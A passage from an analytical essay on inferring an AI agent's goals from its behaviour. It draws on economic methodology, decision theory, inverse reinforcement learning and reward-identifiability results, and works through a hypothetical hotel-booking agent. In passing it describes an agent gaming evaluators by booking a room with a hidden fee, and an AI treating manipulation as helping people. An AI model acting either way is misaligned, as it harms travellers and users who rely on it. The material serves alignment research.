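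Herbert Simon, who spoke at the same meeting, doubted that the theory had passed even the market test. In a comment that Hausman's anthology reprints, he separates three claims:

- *X*: businessmen want to maximize profits.
- *Y*: they can and do make the calculations that this requires.
- *Z*: prices and quantities settle where profits are greatest.

According to Simon, Friedman argues that the theory can be wrong that businesspeople want to maximize profits and that they can and do calculate how, as long as it is right that prices and quantities are at the levels that maximize profits. But nobody has observed that they are, because an economist is no better than a firm at working out the most profitable course. The argument that only profit-maximizing firms survive doesn't help, since nobody can identify which survivors are maximizers. Simon argues that if the claim about prices and quantities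 deserves belief, it must be because it follows from true claims about the people who run firms, and there is strong evidence against the claim that they can and do calculate the most profitable course.

Simon's alternative is a "principle of continuity of approximation", under which a theory's conclusions will be roughly correct if real conditions are close enough to its assumptions. This explains why physicists may ignore the air when they calculate how a heavy ball falls. It also means that how far the assumptions are from the facts matters, contrary to the fourth line of the argument.

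That fourth line is also ambiguous. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, also commenting on Friedman, pointed out that an assumption can be "unrealistic" in several senses. It may leave things out, as every description does. It may be false, or very improbable given the evidence. Or it may describe an ideal case, such as a perfect vacuum, that ordinary objects only approach. Friedman defends false assumptions partly by ridiculing the demand for complete ones. He says a fully realistic theory of the wheat market would have to mention the color of the traders' eyes. Mäki objects in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that having to leave out eye color does not justify a false claim about what traders want. Likewise, "books the cheapest suitable room" is incomplete because it omits how the agent reads web pages. If the agent wants to book chain K, the description is also false about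 the agent's goal.

Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, identifies three kinds of assumption that Friedman conflates. Suppose an analyst assumes that the booking agent never misreads a price, though it sometimes does. If this is a *negligibility assumption*, the analyst is claiming that misreadings are too rare to affect the forecast, which is wrong if they often change the booking. If it is a *domain assumption*, the analyst is claiming that the description covers only bookings without misreadings, so users shouldn't apply it to bookings in currencies that confuse the agent. If it is a *heuristic assumption*, the analyst uses it as a simplification to get started and should later remove it and check that the conclusion still holds. The assumption is literally false in all three cases, but once the analyst says which kind it is, it matters a good deal whether the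 underlying claim is true or the simplification is later removed.

Mäki (2000), in *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, refines the scheme by separating effects too small to detect from effects too small to matter. He also finds part of the scheme in Friedman, who says that only the formula's accuracy can show whether air pressure is "close to zero". On this reading, Friedman is using predictions to test whether the effect of air is negligible. He cares whether that claim is true and disagrees with his critics about how to find out.

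### Friedman as a realist

Mäki goes further and argues that much of the essay is compatible with realism, the view that theories are meant to describe the world truly, including its hidden causes. He distinguishes two uses of "as if". In the first, the theorist claims that things behave as if only certain real forces were at work. Gravity does pull on the ball, and the theorist pretends only that nothing else does. In the second, the theorist claims that things behave as if certain forces were real but believes they are not, as with the light-seeking leaves.

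By this standard, Friedman's comparison between the vacuum and profit maximization fails. Assuming a vacuum sets a disturbing factor, air resistance, to zero. The equivalent assumption about firms would be that no motive other than profit affects what they do. The profit motive corresponds to gravity, because it is the cause the theory identifies. The theory can still be right about that cause if managers also care about fairness, but not if they have no interest in profit.

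The same test applies to goal descriptions. If the booking agent wants low prices but misreads some currencies, "books the cheapest suitable room" isolates a real objective and leaves out a disturbance, the currency errors. If the agent only has a habit of booking K, the same description gives a cause that doesn't exist. The description may miss the same number of bookings in both cases, so the analyst can't tell from the reproduction score which error they have made.

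Mäki calls his interpretation partly a rewriting and says it ignores the passage about leaves. Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics"*, tries to keep that passage. He traces Friedman's method to the sociologist Max Weber's *ideal types*, deliberately one-sided concepts that researchers use to analyze mixed cases. Perfect competition and monopoly are examples, and actual firms mostly fall between them. A model built from ideal types can be false in two ways. It can idealize a real cause, as when a physicist treats gravity as constant during a fall, or it can substitute a different cause with about the same effect, as when Friedman replaces the growth of leaves with a search for sunlight.

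An analyst can improve an idealization by putting back what it left out, such as air resistance, but no series of small corrections will lead from a theory in which leaves calculate to one in which they grow. Hoyningen-Huene nevertheless denies that replacing the real cause with a substitute makes Friedman a full instrumentalist, someone who treats theories purely as devices for prediction. Physicists model the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, although it consists of particles, and can do so without giving up realism. Friedman also offers a reason to expect the substitute and the real cause to have similar effects, which in the case of firms is selection.

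This defense of the essay is plausible, but it means that a good score isn't enough to support an as-if claim. Whoever makes the claim also has to explain why the invented cause and the real one lead to the same behavior, and a reproduction test doesn't provide that explanation.

Friedman's own research also went beyond the strict rule. Hoover quotes a 1963 article in which Friedman and Anna Schwartz imagine that the output of dressmakers' pins had closely tracked the business cycle for ninety years. They say they would still reject the theory that pins drive the cycle, because pin production is a tiny part of the economy and they can't think of any way that changes in it could move the rest. Hoover concludes that Friedman was looking for true causes.

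Picchio's *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered* finds a clearer conflict in Friedman's 1968 address on the Phillips curve, a statistical relation in which unemployment is low when inflation is high. The relation had held up well, and by the usual account, policymakers hoped to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Friedman argued that when prices rise unexpectedly, workers take jobs at wages that look better than they are. Once they notice, they demand higher pay, and unemployment returns to its earlier level while inflation stays high. In the mid-1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together. Some historians dispute how widely economists had trusted the curve, but Picchio's argument does not depend on this. A defender of the curve could have used Friedman's 1953 rule to dismiss his remarks about workers' beliefs as irrelevant to a model that was predicting well.

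### Catching a ball

A fielder running to catch a high ball is another expert who seems to solve equations. An observer can predict where the catch will happen by assuming that the fielder computes the ball's path and runs to its end. But the fielder can reach the same place by a simpler process, which psychologists call the *gaze heuristic*. Once the ball is high in the air, the fielder watches it and runs so that the angle of gaze stays constant. If that angle is 45 degrees, for example, the fielder's distance from the point beneath the ball always equals the ball's height above eye level, so both reach zero together. The fielder does not need to estimate the ball's speed, its spin or the wind.

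A variant also works while the ball is climbing. If there is no air resistance and the ball starts and finishes at eye level, then for someone standing where it will come down, the tangent of the angle of gaze after time *t* is *gt*/(2*v*), where *v* is the ball's horizontal speed. The tangent therefore grows at a steady rate. If its growth speeds up, the ball will pass overhead and the fielder should back up; if it slows, the ball will fall short and the fielder should run in.

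The place of the catch cannot separate this process from calculation, but other observations can.

| Observation | Fielder computes the landing point | Fielder follows the angle of gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Place of an ordinary catch | Landing point | Landing point |
| Route | Can run straight there and wait | Adjusts speed throughout and arrives with the ball |
| The lights go out early in the flight | Can still get close | Has nothing left to steer by |
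| A simulated ball stops obeying gravity | Heads where gravity would have taken it | Keeps responding to the angle |

The route is only suggestive, since a fielder who knew the landing point might still choose to arrive at the last moment. In the 1990s, the psychologists Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed skilled fielders and found that they ran at speeds that kept the tangent growing steadily, which matches the gaze rule more closely than arriving late would. Turning out the lights is a stronger test because it removes information that only one of the two processes still needs.

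Simon's distinction between wanting and calculating applies to both the fielder and the leaves. The fielder wants to catch the ball, so the as-if model is right about the goal and wrong about the method. For leaves, it is wrong about both. Showing that an AI agent follows a simple rule instead of comparing every option therefore does not show that it lacks the objective. The rule might be its way of pursuing that objective, or it might follow the rule without having the objective at all.

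### From surviving firms to trained agents

"The agent acts as if it wants low prices" is a sound as-if claim if it forecasts bookings well and is used only for forecasting. Treating it as more than a summary of the log requires a reason to expect the agent to behave like one that has this goal. Selection is the obvious candidate, because training, like a market, selects on results. It makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever inside the system produced them. In situations like those it trained on, the system should therefore act as if it sought a high score.

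The argument is stronger for training than for firms in one respect. Simon complained that nobody can tell which firms are maximizing. Developers can see the score of every training output, and for a task as simple as finding the cheapest room, they can work out the best possible score and check how close the system came to it.

But the argument does not identify an objective, just as Friedman's does not identify what managers want. All three kinds of booking agent would have scored perfectly on the logged bookings, so selection explains why each description fits the log, but not which description is correct.

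A market rewards returns, the quantity that firms supposedly maximize, but training rewards high grades from evaluators, which may not reflect the goal in the description. Selection through training therefore supports "as if it wants low prices" only in situations where lower prices get higher grades.

How often a situation came up in training matters too. Suppose a booking earns one point if the room is the cheapest suitable one and nothing otherwise, and an independent hotel undercuts K in 2 of every 1,000 training bookings. An agent that always books K averages 0.998 points, only 0.002 less than a perfect agent. If the agent learns by trial and error and never tries the independent hotel, it won't discover even that small gain. The same would be true of a firm whose bad habit costs it money once a decade.

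Markets also keep selecting among firms as conditions change, so a firm with an outdated habit loses money until it adapts or closes. But training usually stops or pauses when developers release a system. If a later change makes the agent's habits harmful to travelers, no comparable pressure corrects them unless the developers resume training with grades that reflect the harm. The argument therefore supports few conclusions about behavior in new environments.

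As Mäki recalls, the economist Tjalling Koopmans insisted in 1957 that anyone who defends profit maximization by appeal to selection should study the selection process itself. For a trained agent, this means finding out which situations came up in training, what the evaluators could see and which alternatives the agent tried. Suppose listings like the $80 one with the extra fee at the desk were common in training, the agent tried rooms with and without a fee, and the evaluators saw only list prices. Selection then gives a reason to expect the agent to book the $80 listing over an independent hotel that costs less in total. If no training booking involved a hidden fee, selection gives no reason to expect either choice.

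## How many objectives fit the same behavior, and does simplicity choose among them?

Suppose an analyst had a list of what the booking agent would do in every situation it could meet. The analyst could predict every booking without mentioning goals, but would need further assumptions to infer an objective from the list. Decision theorists encountered this problem long before anyone tried to infer the goals of machines.

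### Choices depend on beliefs

Economists who use "revealed preference" infer what people want from what they choose. Hausman objects that we can infer a preference from a choice only if we know what the chooser believes, as with the agent that thought K was always cheapest. Romeo takes poison when he could have lived with Juliet, but only because he believes she is dead.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a case in which the same action fits two opposite objectives. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have judged from the cards that Bob probably had a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he had the tens.

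In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey tried to measure people's beliefs from their choices alone. Bradley notes in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that any such attempt has to determine belief and desire at the same time. Ramsey started with a gamble on something the agent doesn't care about in itself, such as a coin toss. If an agent prefers a suite to a single room but has no preference between "suite if heads, single if tails" and the reverse, it must consider heads and tails equally likely. Its choices among more gambles on the coin can then be used to measure how much it values other rooms, and those values help to measure its other beliefs.

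A *representation theorem* makes this kind of reasoning exact. The best-known one, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns lotteries with known odds. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists its four conditions:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- It never ranks lotteries in a circle.
- Its preferences don't reverse abruptly when the odds change slightly.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one it prefers.

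If these hold, there is a utility function *u*, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can find *u* by giving the best outcome 1 and the worst 0. If the agent is indifferent between a middling room and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of the best room and a 30 percent chance of the worst, the middling room has a utility of 0.7. Every other utility function that works has the form *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive, so it can differ from *u* only in where zero is and how large the unit is.

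The theorem proves only that an analyst can describe such preferences as maximizing expected utility, not that the agent contains a utility function or calculates with one. Its uniqueness result also holds only among descriptions that use the expected-utility rule.

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, shows what happens without that restriction. Suppose an agent is choosing between two rooms for a trip. The non-refundable room has a utility of 10 if the trip goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't, and the refundable room has utilities of 8 and 6. If the agent believes that the trip has a 0.7 chance of going ahead, the expected utilities are 7 and 7.4, and it books the refundable room. Zynda's alternative replaces each probability *p* with a degree of belief 9*p* + 1, so that belief runs from 1 to 10. The agent now believes to degree 7.3 that the trip will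 go ahead and to degree 3.7 that it won't. These degrees break the laws of probability because they add up to 11, while certainty is 10. But if the agent weights each utility by its degree of belief minus 1, the rooms score 63 and 66.6. Scores calculated this way are always nine times the expected utilities, so the two descriptions agree on every choice.

One can reply that 0.7 and 7.3 are two labels for the same state of mind, just as 20°C and 68°F are two labels for the same temperature. Elliott's *Realism and representations in decision theory* distinguishes numerical, scalar and structural versions of realism that one might use to answer such alternatives. Zynda's description also keeps the same utilities, so it doesn't change what the agent wants.

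Another alternative does change what the agent wants. Suppose the agent thinks the trip has an even chance of going ahead, and that the utilities are 14 and 0 for the non-refundable room and 11.2 and 3.6 for the refundable one. The expected utilities are again 7 and 7.4. On this account, the agent thinks cancellation is more likely and cares less about what happens after it. Theorems that derive both beliefs and utilities from choices usually exclude this account by assuming that an outcome is worth the same to the agent in every state of the world. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reject the use of such theorems to say what beliefs and utilities are.

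An agent's choices can reveal a good deal about its beliefs if an analyst already knows what it wants, but Levine says that recovering the goal and the beliefs together from behavior alone is impossible without further assumptions. Levine describes a doctor-like agent that picks one of two treatments. Suppose treatment A can work only if a hidden condition is present and treatment B only if it is absent. An experimenter sets the chance that the condition is present, tells the agent that chance, and finds that it switches from B to A at 40 percent. At that point the two treatments must look equally good to the agent. If it values all cures equally, 0.4 times A's success rate must equal 0.6 times B's, so it must believe that A is 1.5 times as effective as B. If it values a cure by A twice as much as a cure by B, the same switch implies that it believes A is only 0.75 times as effective.

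### Reward functions with the same best policy

AI researchers face the same problem when they try to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each step an agent takes. We assume for now that the agent's beliefs are correct and that it chooses the policy with the highest total reward. Rewards usually count for less the later they come. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

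Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to recover an agent's reward function from its optimal behavior. They found that any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) points out that one of these is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then earns a total of zero, so whatever the agent does is optimal.

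For a world with finitely many states, Ng and Russell's test is a list of inequalities. In each state, the agent's action must lead to at least as much future reward as any other action would. A reward of zero in every state passes because every comparison is a tie. If two reward functions pass, any weighted sum of them with positive weights also passes, so the candidates form a continuous range.

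To choose among the reward functions that fit the behavior, Ng and Russell looked for one that puts the agent's action as far ahead of the next-best action as possible, while capping the size of the rewards and preferring few nonzero values. This excludes the reward that is zero everywhere, but the behavior isn't evidence that the gap is wide. An agent that barely cares about price would still book the cheapest room every time if nothing else mattered to it. A better reason to discard the zero reward as a goal description is that it would fail a reproduction test, since an executor told only that the agent wants nothing has no reason to pick one hotel over another.

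Other alternatives predict just as well as the original. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied *reward shaping*, in which developers add extra rewards to guide a system's learning. They showed that one kind of addition never changes which policies are best:

R′ = R + γΦ(next) − Φ(current)

Here R is the original reward for a step, and Φ is any function that gives each state a number, with zero for states where the task ends. Suppose an agent starts in state *s*. It can go to *m* for a reward of 0 and then to A for a reward of 1, or it can go straight to B for a reward of 0.5. Suppose also that Φ(*m*) is 10 and Φ is 0 for every other state.

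| | Original reward | Φ(*m*) = 10 | Φ(*s*) = 0.9, Φ(*m*) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* to *m* | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| *m* to A | 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| *s* to B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.4 |
| Total through *m* | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 | 0 |
| Total through B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The route through *m* is still worth 0.9, so the agent still takes it. But anyone who took the new rewards to be what the agent wants would conclude that it wants to reach *m* and avoid A, when under the original rewards it values *m* only as a way to reach A.

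This works because the Φ of every state after the first enters the total twice, and the two terms cancel. The agent gains γ × 10 on reaching *m* and loses 10 on leaving it one step later, when a loss of 10 counts for only γ × 10. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same for all paths from that state. A bonus for reaching *m* with no matching loss on leaving could lead the agent away from a better route or, if the agent could return to *m*, keep it going in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve optimal behavior in every environment.

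In the last column of the table, each Φ is the best total available from that state. The rewards become 0, 0 and −0.4, which look like those of an agent that wants nothing and only dislikes B. An agent with these rewards does not need to plan, because choosing the better immediate reward at each step leads it to A. If the path from *m* to A closes, so that *m* leads nowhere, a planning agent will go to B under any of the three sets of rewards. An agent that looks only one step ahead will still go to *m*, because 0 is more than −0.4. So this difference between pursuing A and habitually avoiding B shows in behavior, but only once the environment changes.

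### How much the data leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions various kinds of data can't distinguish, even in unlimited amounts. A reward function is *partially identifiable* when the data rule out some candidates but leave more than one.

An agent's mistakes can narrow the range of objectives that fit its behavior. An agent that always takes the better route in the example shows only that it prefers 0.9 to 0.5. Suppose instead that the agent sometimes takes the worse route, and does so more often when the routes are closer in value. In a common model of such mistakes, the agent takes the route through *m* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × 0.4)), where 0.4 is the difference in value and β measures how reliably the agent chooses. If β is 5, the agent goes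 through *m* 88 percent of the time. Doubling the rewards would raise this to 98 percent, so an analyst who knows β can infer the size of the rewards from the frequency of mistakes. The analyst has to know β because halving it would cancel the doubling, as with the penalties that Yamin and colleagues fitted. Skalse and colleagues prove that even an analyst who knows β cannot use this kind of behavior to distinguish a reward function from its shaped versions.

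Comparisons between pieces of behavior can tell these rewards apart, at least in theory. Under the original rewards, the single step from *s* to *m* is worth less than the step from *s* to B, but with Φ(*m*) = 10 it is worth far more. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a judge whose noise follows a known pattern compares all possible fragments of behavior, the comparisons determine the reward for every possible step. However, the judge must rate each fragment only by the reward earned within it, not by where it leads. This may be hard for people, since a traveler comparing a walk to the station with eating a sandwich will probably consider the train they could catch. If the judge instead compares whole courses of action from the start, much of the ambiguity due to shaping returns.

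Chance creates a different ambiguity. Suppose hotel K upgrades half its guests at random, and consider three agents with different feelings about upgrades.

| | Reward for an upgrade | Reward for a standard room | Average if K upgrades 50% | Average if K upgrades 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to upgrades | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loves upgrades | 6 | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| Dislikes upgrades | −6.5 | 8.5 | 1 | −5 |

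While K upgrades half its guests, all three agents value a booking there at 1 and make the same choices. When K starts upgrading 90 percent, the values they assign to a booking diverge. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when a new environment changes the odds of what follows an action, reward functions that were indistinguishable before can assign that action any average value. The proof requires that rewards can depend on what happens after the agent acts. Ruling that out would remove the ambiguity, but it would require assuming that the agent doesn't care whether it gets the upgrade.

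Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred objective will be used. Skalse and colleagues point out that most kinds of data are enough to compute the best policy for the same environment, because every reward function that still fits the data leads to a policy that is also best under the true reward. Friedman would have approved of that standard, but it is much too lenient for finding out whether the agent likes upgrades.

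Similar ambiguity arises with language models. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) infers a reward from the same kind of data as *The Alignment Auditor*, pairs of answers from before and after training. The reward is again a weighted sum of text features, and it must be at least as high for the later answer in each pair. Many sets of weights satisfy this, including all zeros. Patel and colleagues therefore require a minimum gap on the pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or almost ties, and they prove that this shrinks the set of possible rewards.

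It is less clear how much the stricter requirement shrinks the set of possible rewards. Multiplying every weight by 100 widens all the gaps between scores without changing which answer scores higher. So unless something limits the size of the weights, any reward that ranks the difficult pairs correctly will also meet the stricter requirement when multiplied by a large enough number. The training method penalizes some large weights, which makes the requirement harder to meet, but the proof still doesn't narrow the set to one reward.

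### When the agent's rationality is unknown

All these results assume that the agent chooses well or makes mistakes in a known pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They use the term *planner* for whatever turns a reward function into a policy, and ask which combinations of planner and reward would produce the observed policy. Here are four combinations for an agent that always books the cheapest suitable room.

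| What the agent wants | How it chooses | Its booking from rooms at $90, $120 and $150 |
|---|---|---|
| Low prices | Takes what it wants most | $90 |
| High prices | Takes what it wants least | $90 |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | $90 |
| To do whatever the fixed rule prescribes | Takes what it wants most | $90 |

The four accounts share a policy, so they predict the same booking in every environment. Observing the agent elsewhere can't distinguish them, though it could distinguish the three attitudes to upgrades. Any reward function fits any policy if it is paired with a suitable planner. For example, an analyst can claim that the agent loves blue carpets and add a planner that ignores this preference and books the cheapest room.

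A helper trying to act on the agent's behalf could therefore choose a very bad policy. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm as *regret*, the difference between the reward the best policy would earn and the reward the chosen policy earns. They apply an earlier theorem to show that whatever the helper does, some reward function consistent with the behavior gives at least half the maximum possible regret.

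Armstrong and Mindermann test whether simplicity can rule out needlessly complicated explanations, such as an agent that wants high prices but always books the lowest. They use a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, and find that an explanation with no goal can be nearly as simple as the simplest possible one. Suppose the shortest program for the agent's policy takes 10,000 bits. Any combination of planner and reward that fits the behavior also yields the policy, because one can run the planner on the reward. If the instruction to do so takes 50 bits, no such combination can be shorter than 9,950 bits. But a programmer can take the 10,000-bit program and add perhaps another 50 bits to label it a fixed rule and attach a reward of zero. This describes an agent with no goal in 10,050 bits, within 100 bits of the shortest possible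 combination.

Reversing both the wants and the planner also lengthens the description by only two minus signs. For the booking agent, the absurd account may even be shorter. A program for the sensible account has to negate each price to get a reward before picking the largest, while a program for the absurd one uses the price itself as the reward and picks the smallest.

A few bits can matter if simplicity is applied strictly. A common rule halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so ten bits would change the odds by a factor of about a thousand. But which account is longer depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible combination and all others require very long programs. Such a language would favor the sensible combination only because its designer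 already knew which one was sensible. Their result fails for this language, so they restrict it to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps for building the absurd combinations are short. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that, for humans, the sensible account is much longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify every human bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to define rationality, which people disagree about and sometimes change their minds about. In thousands of years, nobody has found a simple way to derive such an account from behavior. They present this as a conjecture, and it seems doubtful for the booking agent, where "wants low prices and chooses well" is about as short as an account can be. Even without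 the conjecture, simplicity doesn't decide between the sensible and absurd accounts, because they are too close in length.

Other measures of simplicity have similar gaps. Counting a program's running time along with its length doesn't exclude the agent with no goal, since a fixed rule runs as fast as the policy itself. Penalizing only complicated rewards favors a reward of zero, and penalizing only complicated planners favors the agent that wants to follow its rule. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated leaves a gap too, because an analyst could divide the situations into two groups and treat the agent as having no goal in one and as wanting to follow its rule in the other.

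The account with no goal, however, depends on calling the agent's program a fixed rule. The shortest program for the booking agent's policy may compare prices and select the lowest, and calling it a fixed rule does not change what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann make a related point about Alice, whose decision to call could come from either of two programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, which would suggest that she wants money. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behavior and calls when it is below half, which would suggest that she wants Bob to win. Reading the programs this way still assumes that a variable with a name like "chance of winning" stands for that.

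### Mistakes and preferences

People attribute goals to each other all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what roughly rational behavior looks like, and that these *normative assumptions* cannot come from observation alone. The assumptions depend on context. A chess champion who wins a game with a large prize at stake was almost certainly trying to win, but a parent who beats a small child at chess may have been trying to lose.

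The simplest assumption an analyst can add is that the agent is rational apart from random noise. This works badly when the mistakes are systematic. If the booking agent's currency errors always involve yen, it may keep booking the same expensive hotel in Tokyo. Random noise would spread its mistakes over many hotels, so an analyst who expects only noise will conclude that the agent likes that hotel. Some researchers instead model particular human biases, such as a tendency to plan only a short way ahead, and infer them together with the person's wants. Another approach starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the observed behavior. Both approaches require some prior idea of what kinds of mistakes to expect.

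In 2015, Paul Christiano posed a deliberately easy version of the problem, which assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this version far from solved. A perfectly accurate model of the person will only imitate them, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, an AI system needs a model of those mistakes to determine which parts of their behavior to drop. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" and doubts that it is any easier to write than a complete model of human behavior.

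"Wants low prices but misreads yen" and "wants low prices but likes that hotel" both reproduce the log of the Tokyo bookings. A developer who accepts the first description will fix the currency conversion, while one who accepts the second may leave the agent alone. Showing the agent the same prices in dollars would be a fair test, but if it then books a cheaper hotel, an analyst can still say that it likes expensive rooms when the prices are in yen. Most people would reject this explanation because that is a strange thing to want, and that judgment is a normative assumption.

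Suppose someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that one can describe this person either as rationally pursuing a new want or as having the same wants as before and failing to act on them. Both descriptions predict the purchase. An AI system that uses the first description will treat successfully manipulating people as helping them.

Christiano's argument implies that inferring people's objectives from their behavior may be feasible for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. Those conditions don't hold for designing a city. Christiano also suspects that the most principled answer to what the human brain is optimizing would be something like reproductive success, which isn't the objective someone trying to help people needs to find.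 The corresponding answer for an AI system would be its training objective.

An AI system's training gives some grounds for assumptions about its rationality. A booking agent with excellent grades must be competent at something that produces good grades, so an analyst can reasonably treat its rare expensive bookings as mistakes if they resemble cases that seldom appeared in training. Assumptions borrowed from human psychology are riskier. A language model that proposes goal descriptions has learned from human writing what people usually want and how they usually fail. This helps by making it unlikely to propose that an agent wants high prices and always fails to get them, but it may also lead the model to overlook a goal or an error that no human would have.

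### Which ambiguities matter

Some of these alternative descriptions only change the notation, while others attribute different goals to the agent. They also differ in whether any behavior could distinguish them from the original.

| Alternative description | Where it predicts the same behavior | Effect on what the agent is said to want |
|---|---|---|
| All utilities doubled, with any noise adjusted to match | Everywhere | None |
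| Zynda's beliefs from 1 to 10 | Everywhere | None |
| Shaped rewards, with the same planner and discount | Everywhere | Love of *m* and dread of A, but the same ranking of routes |
| Different beliefs about cancellation, with utilities to match | Until the agent learns the true odds | Cancelled trips matter less |
| Reward moved between upgrades and standard rooms | While the odds of an upgrade stay the same | Indifference becomes love or dislike |
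| Wants high prices, takes what it wants least | Everywhere | Reversed |
| Wants nothing, follows a fixed rule | Everywhere | The goal disappears |

The descriptions of upgrades and cancellations make different predictions in some environments, so experiments in several environments can help to choose between them. Observing more behavior doesn't help with the last two rows, so an analyst has to rely on assumptions about the planner or on evidence from inside the agent.

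Shaping falls between these cases. The shaped and original rewards express the same preferences over complete routes. But if the agent has an internal signal that rises when it reaches *m* and falls when it reaches A, the shaped rewards might describe that signal better than the original ones do. "Seeks *m*" would then describe the signal fairly well but misstate the goal, since the agent visits *m* only because it leads to A.

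The executor in a reproduction test usually assumes a planner, which is the way an agent turns its wants into choices, without anyone noticing. Given the description "wants high prices", the executor will assume the agent is competent and book the $150 room, which doesn't match the log. It will book the $90 room, as the log shows, if the description is "wants high prices but always takes the option it wants least". The test therefore scores a claim about what the agent wants together with a claim about how well it pursues those wants, and the second claim is often missing from the description.

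## Which further tests can tell rival objectives apart?

A well-chosen booking can help tell whether the booking agent wants low prices or high grades, because the two accounts predict different choices. But no booking can distinguish the sensible account, that it wants low prices, from the perverse account that it wants high prices but always takes what it wants least, because both predict the same choice every time.

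### Two kinds of underdetermination

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. To predict anything, a physicist combines the hypothesis with assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. If the prediction fails, something in the combination is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show what. Duhem's example was the speed of light in water. The theory that light consists of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, while the wave theory implied that it travels slower. In 1850, Léon Foucault found that it travels slower. Duhem argued that this refuted only the combination of the particle theory and its supporting assumptions, so someone could have kept the particles by changing one of the assumptions. Foucault's experiment also compared only the two theories that people had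 thought of.

Similarly, suppose the booking agent picks chain K's $120 room over an independent hotel's $90 room. The choice counts against "wants low prices" only if the agent saw the cheaper room, read both prices correctly and considered both rooms suitable. An analyst can often check such assumptions one at a time, so Duhem's point is a reason to run more tests.

The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that we can keep any statement, whatever we observe, if we change enough of our other beliefs. He later considered whether two conflicting theories could fit all possible observations. In a standard example, Newton's mechanics predicts the same observations whether the solar system as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant speed in a straight line, so if Newton's mechanics is true, no experiment can show which is the case.

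Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), considers convincing cases of this permanent kind rare and worries more about the temporary kind. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they knew of when a rival nobody had thought of fitted the evidence as well. Darwin, for example, explained heredity by proposing that each part of the body sheds particles that collect in the reproductive cells. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material.

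A well-designed test can also mislead an analyst who has left out a rival description. Suppose the booking site sorts rooms by list price and the agent takes the first suitable room on the page. This habit reproduces the log. It also predicts the same booking as the price description when an independent hotel undercuts K, because the cheaper room moves to the top. In the test with the hidden fee, the $80 listing comes first, so the agent books it, and an analyst who has only the three original descriptions will conclude that the agent wants high grades. Shuffling the listings would expose the habit, but an analyst would do this only after thinking of the habit as a possible explanation.

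Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued against permanent underdetermination in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991). Theories make predictions only with the help of background assumptions, and scientists revise those assumptions. New instruments also extend what people can observe. They concluded that two theories can be judged equivalent only relative to what is known at the time.

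The hidden fee example supports them. If everyone, including the agent, believes that the evaluators see full prices, the price and score descriptions both predict the $90 room. If the analyst and the agent then learn that evaluators see only list prices, the score description predicts the $80 listing instead, though its wording hasn't changed. A new measurement could also help, such as a record of whether the agent opens the grading rules before it chooses.

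New knowledge can also remove a difference between the predictions of rival descriptions. If the analyst discovers that the agent cannot learn what the evaluators see, the hidden fee may no longer distinguish the two descriptions. No discovery about hotels or evaluators will distinguish "wants low prices and chooses well" from "wants high prices and takes what it wants least", because the two will still predict the same choices.

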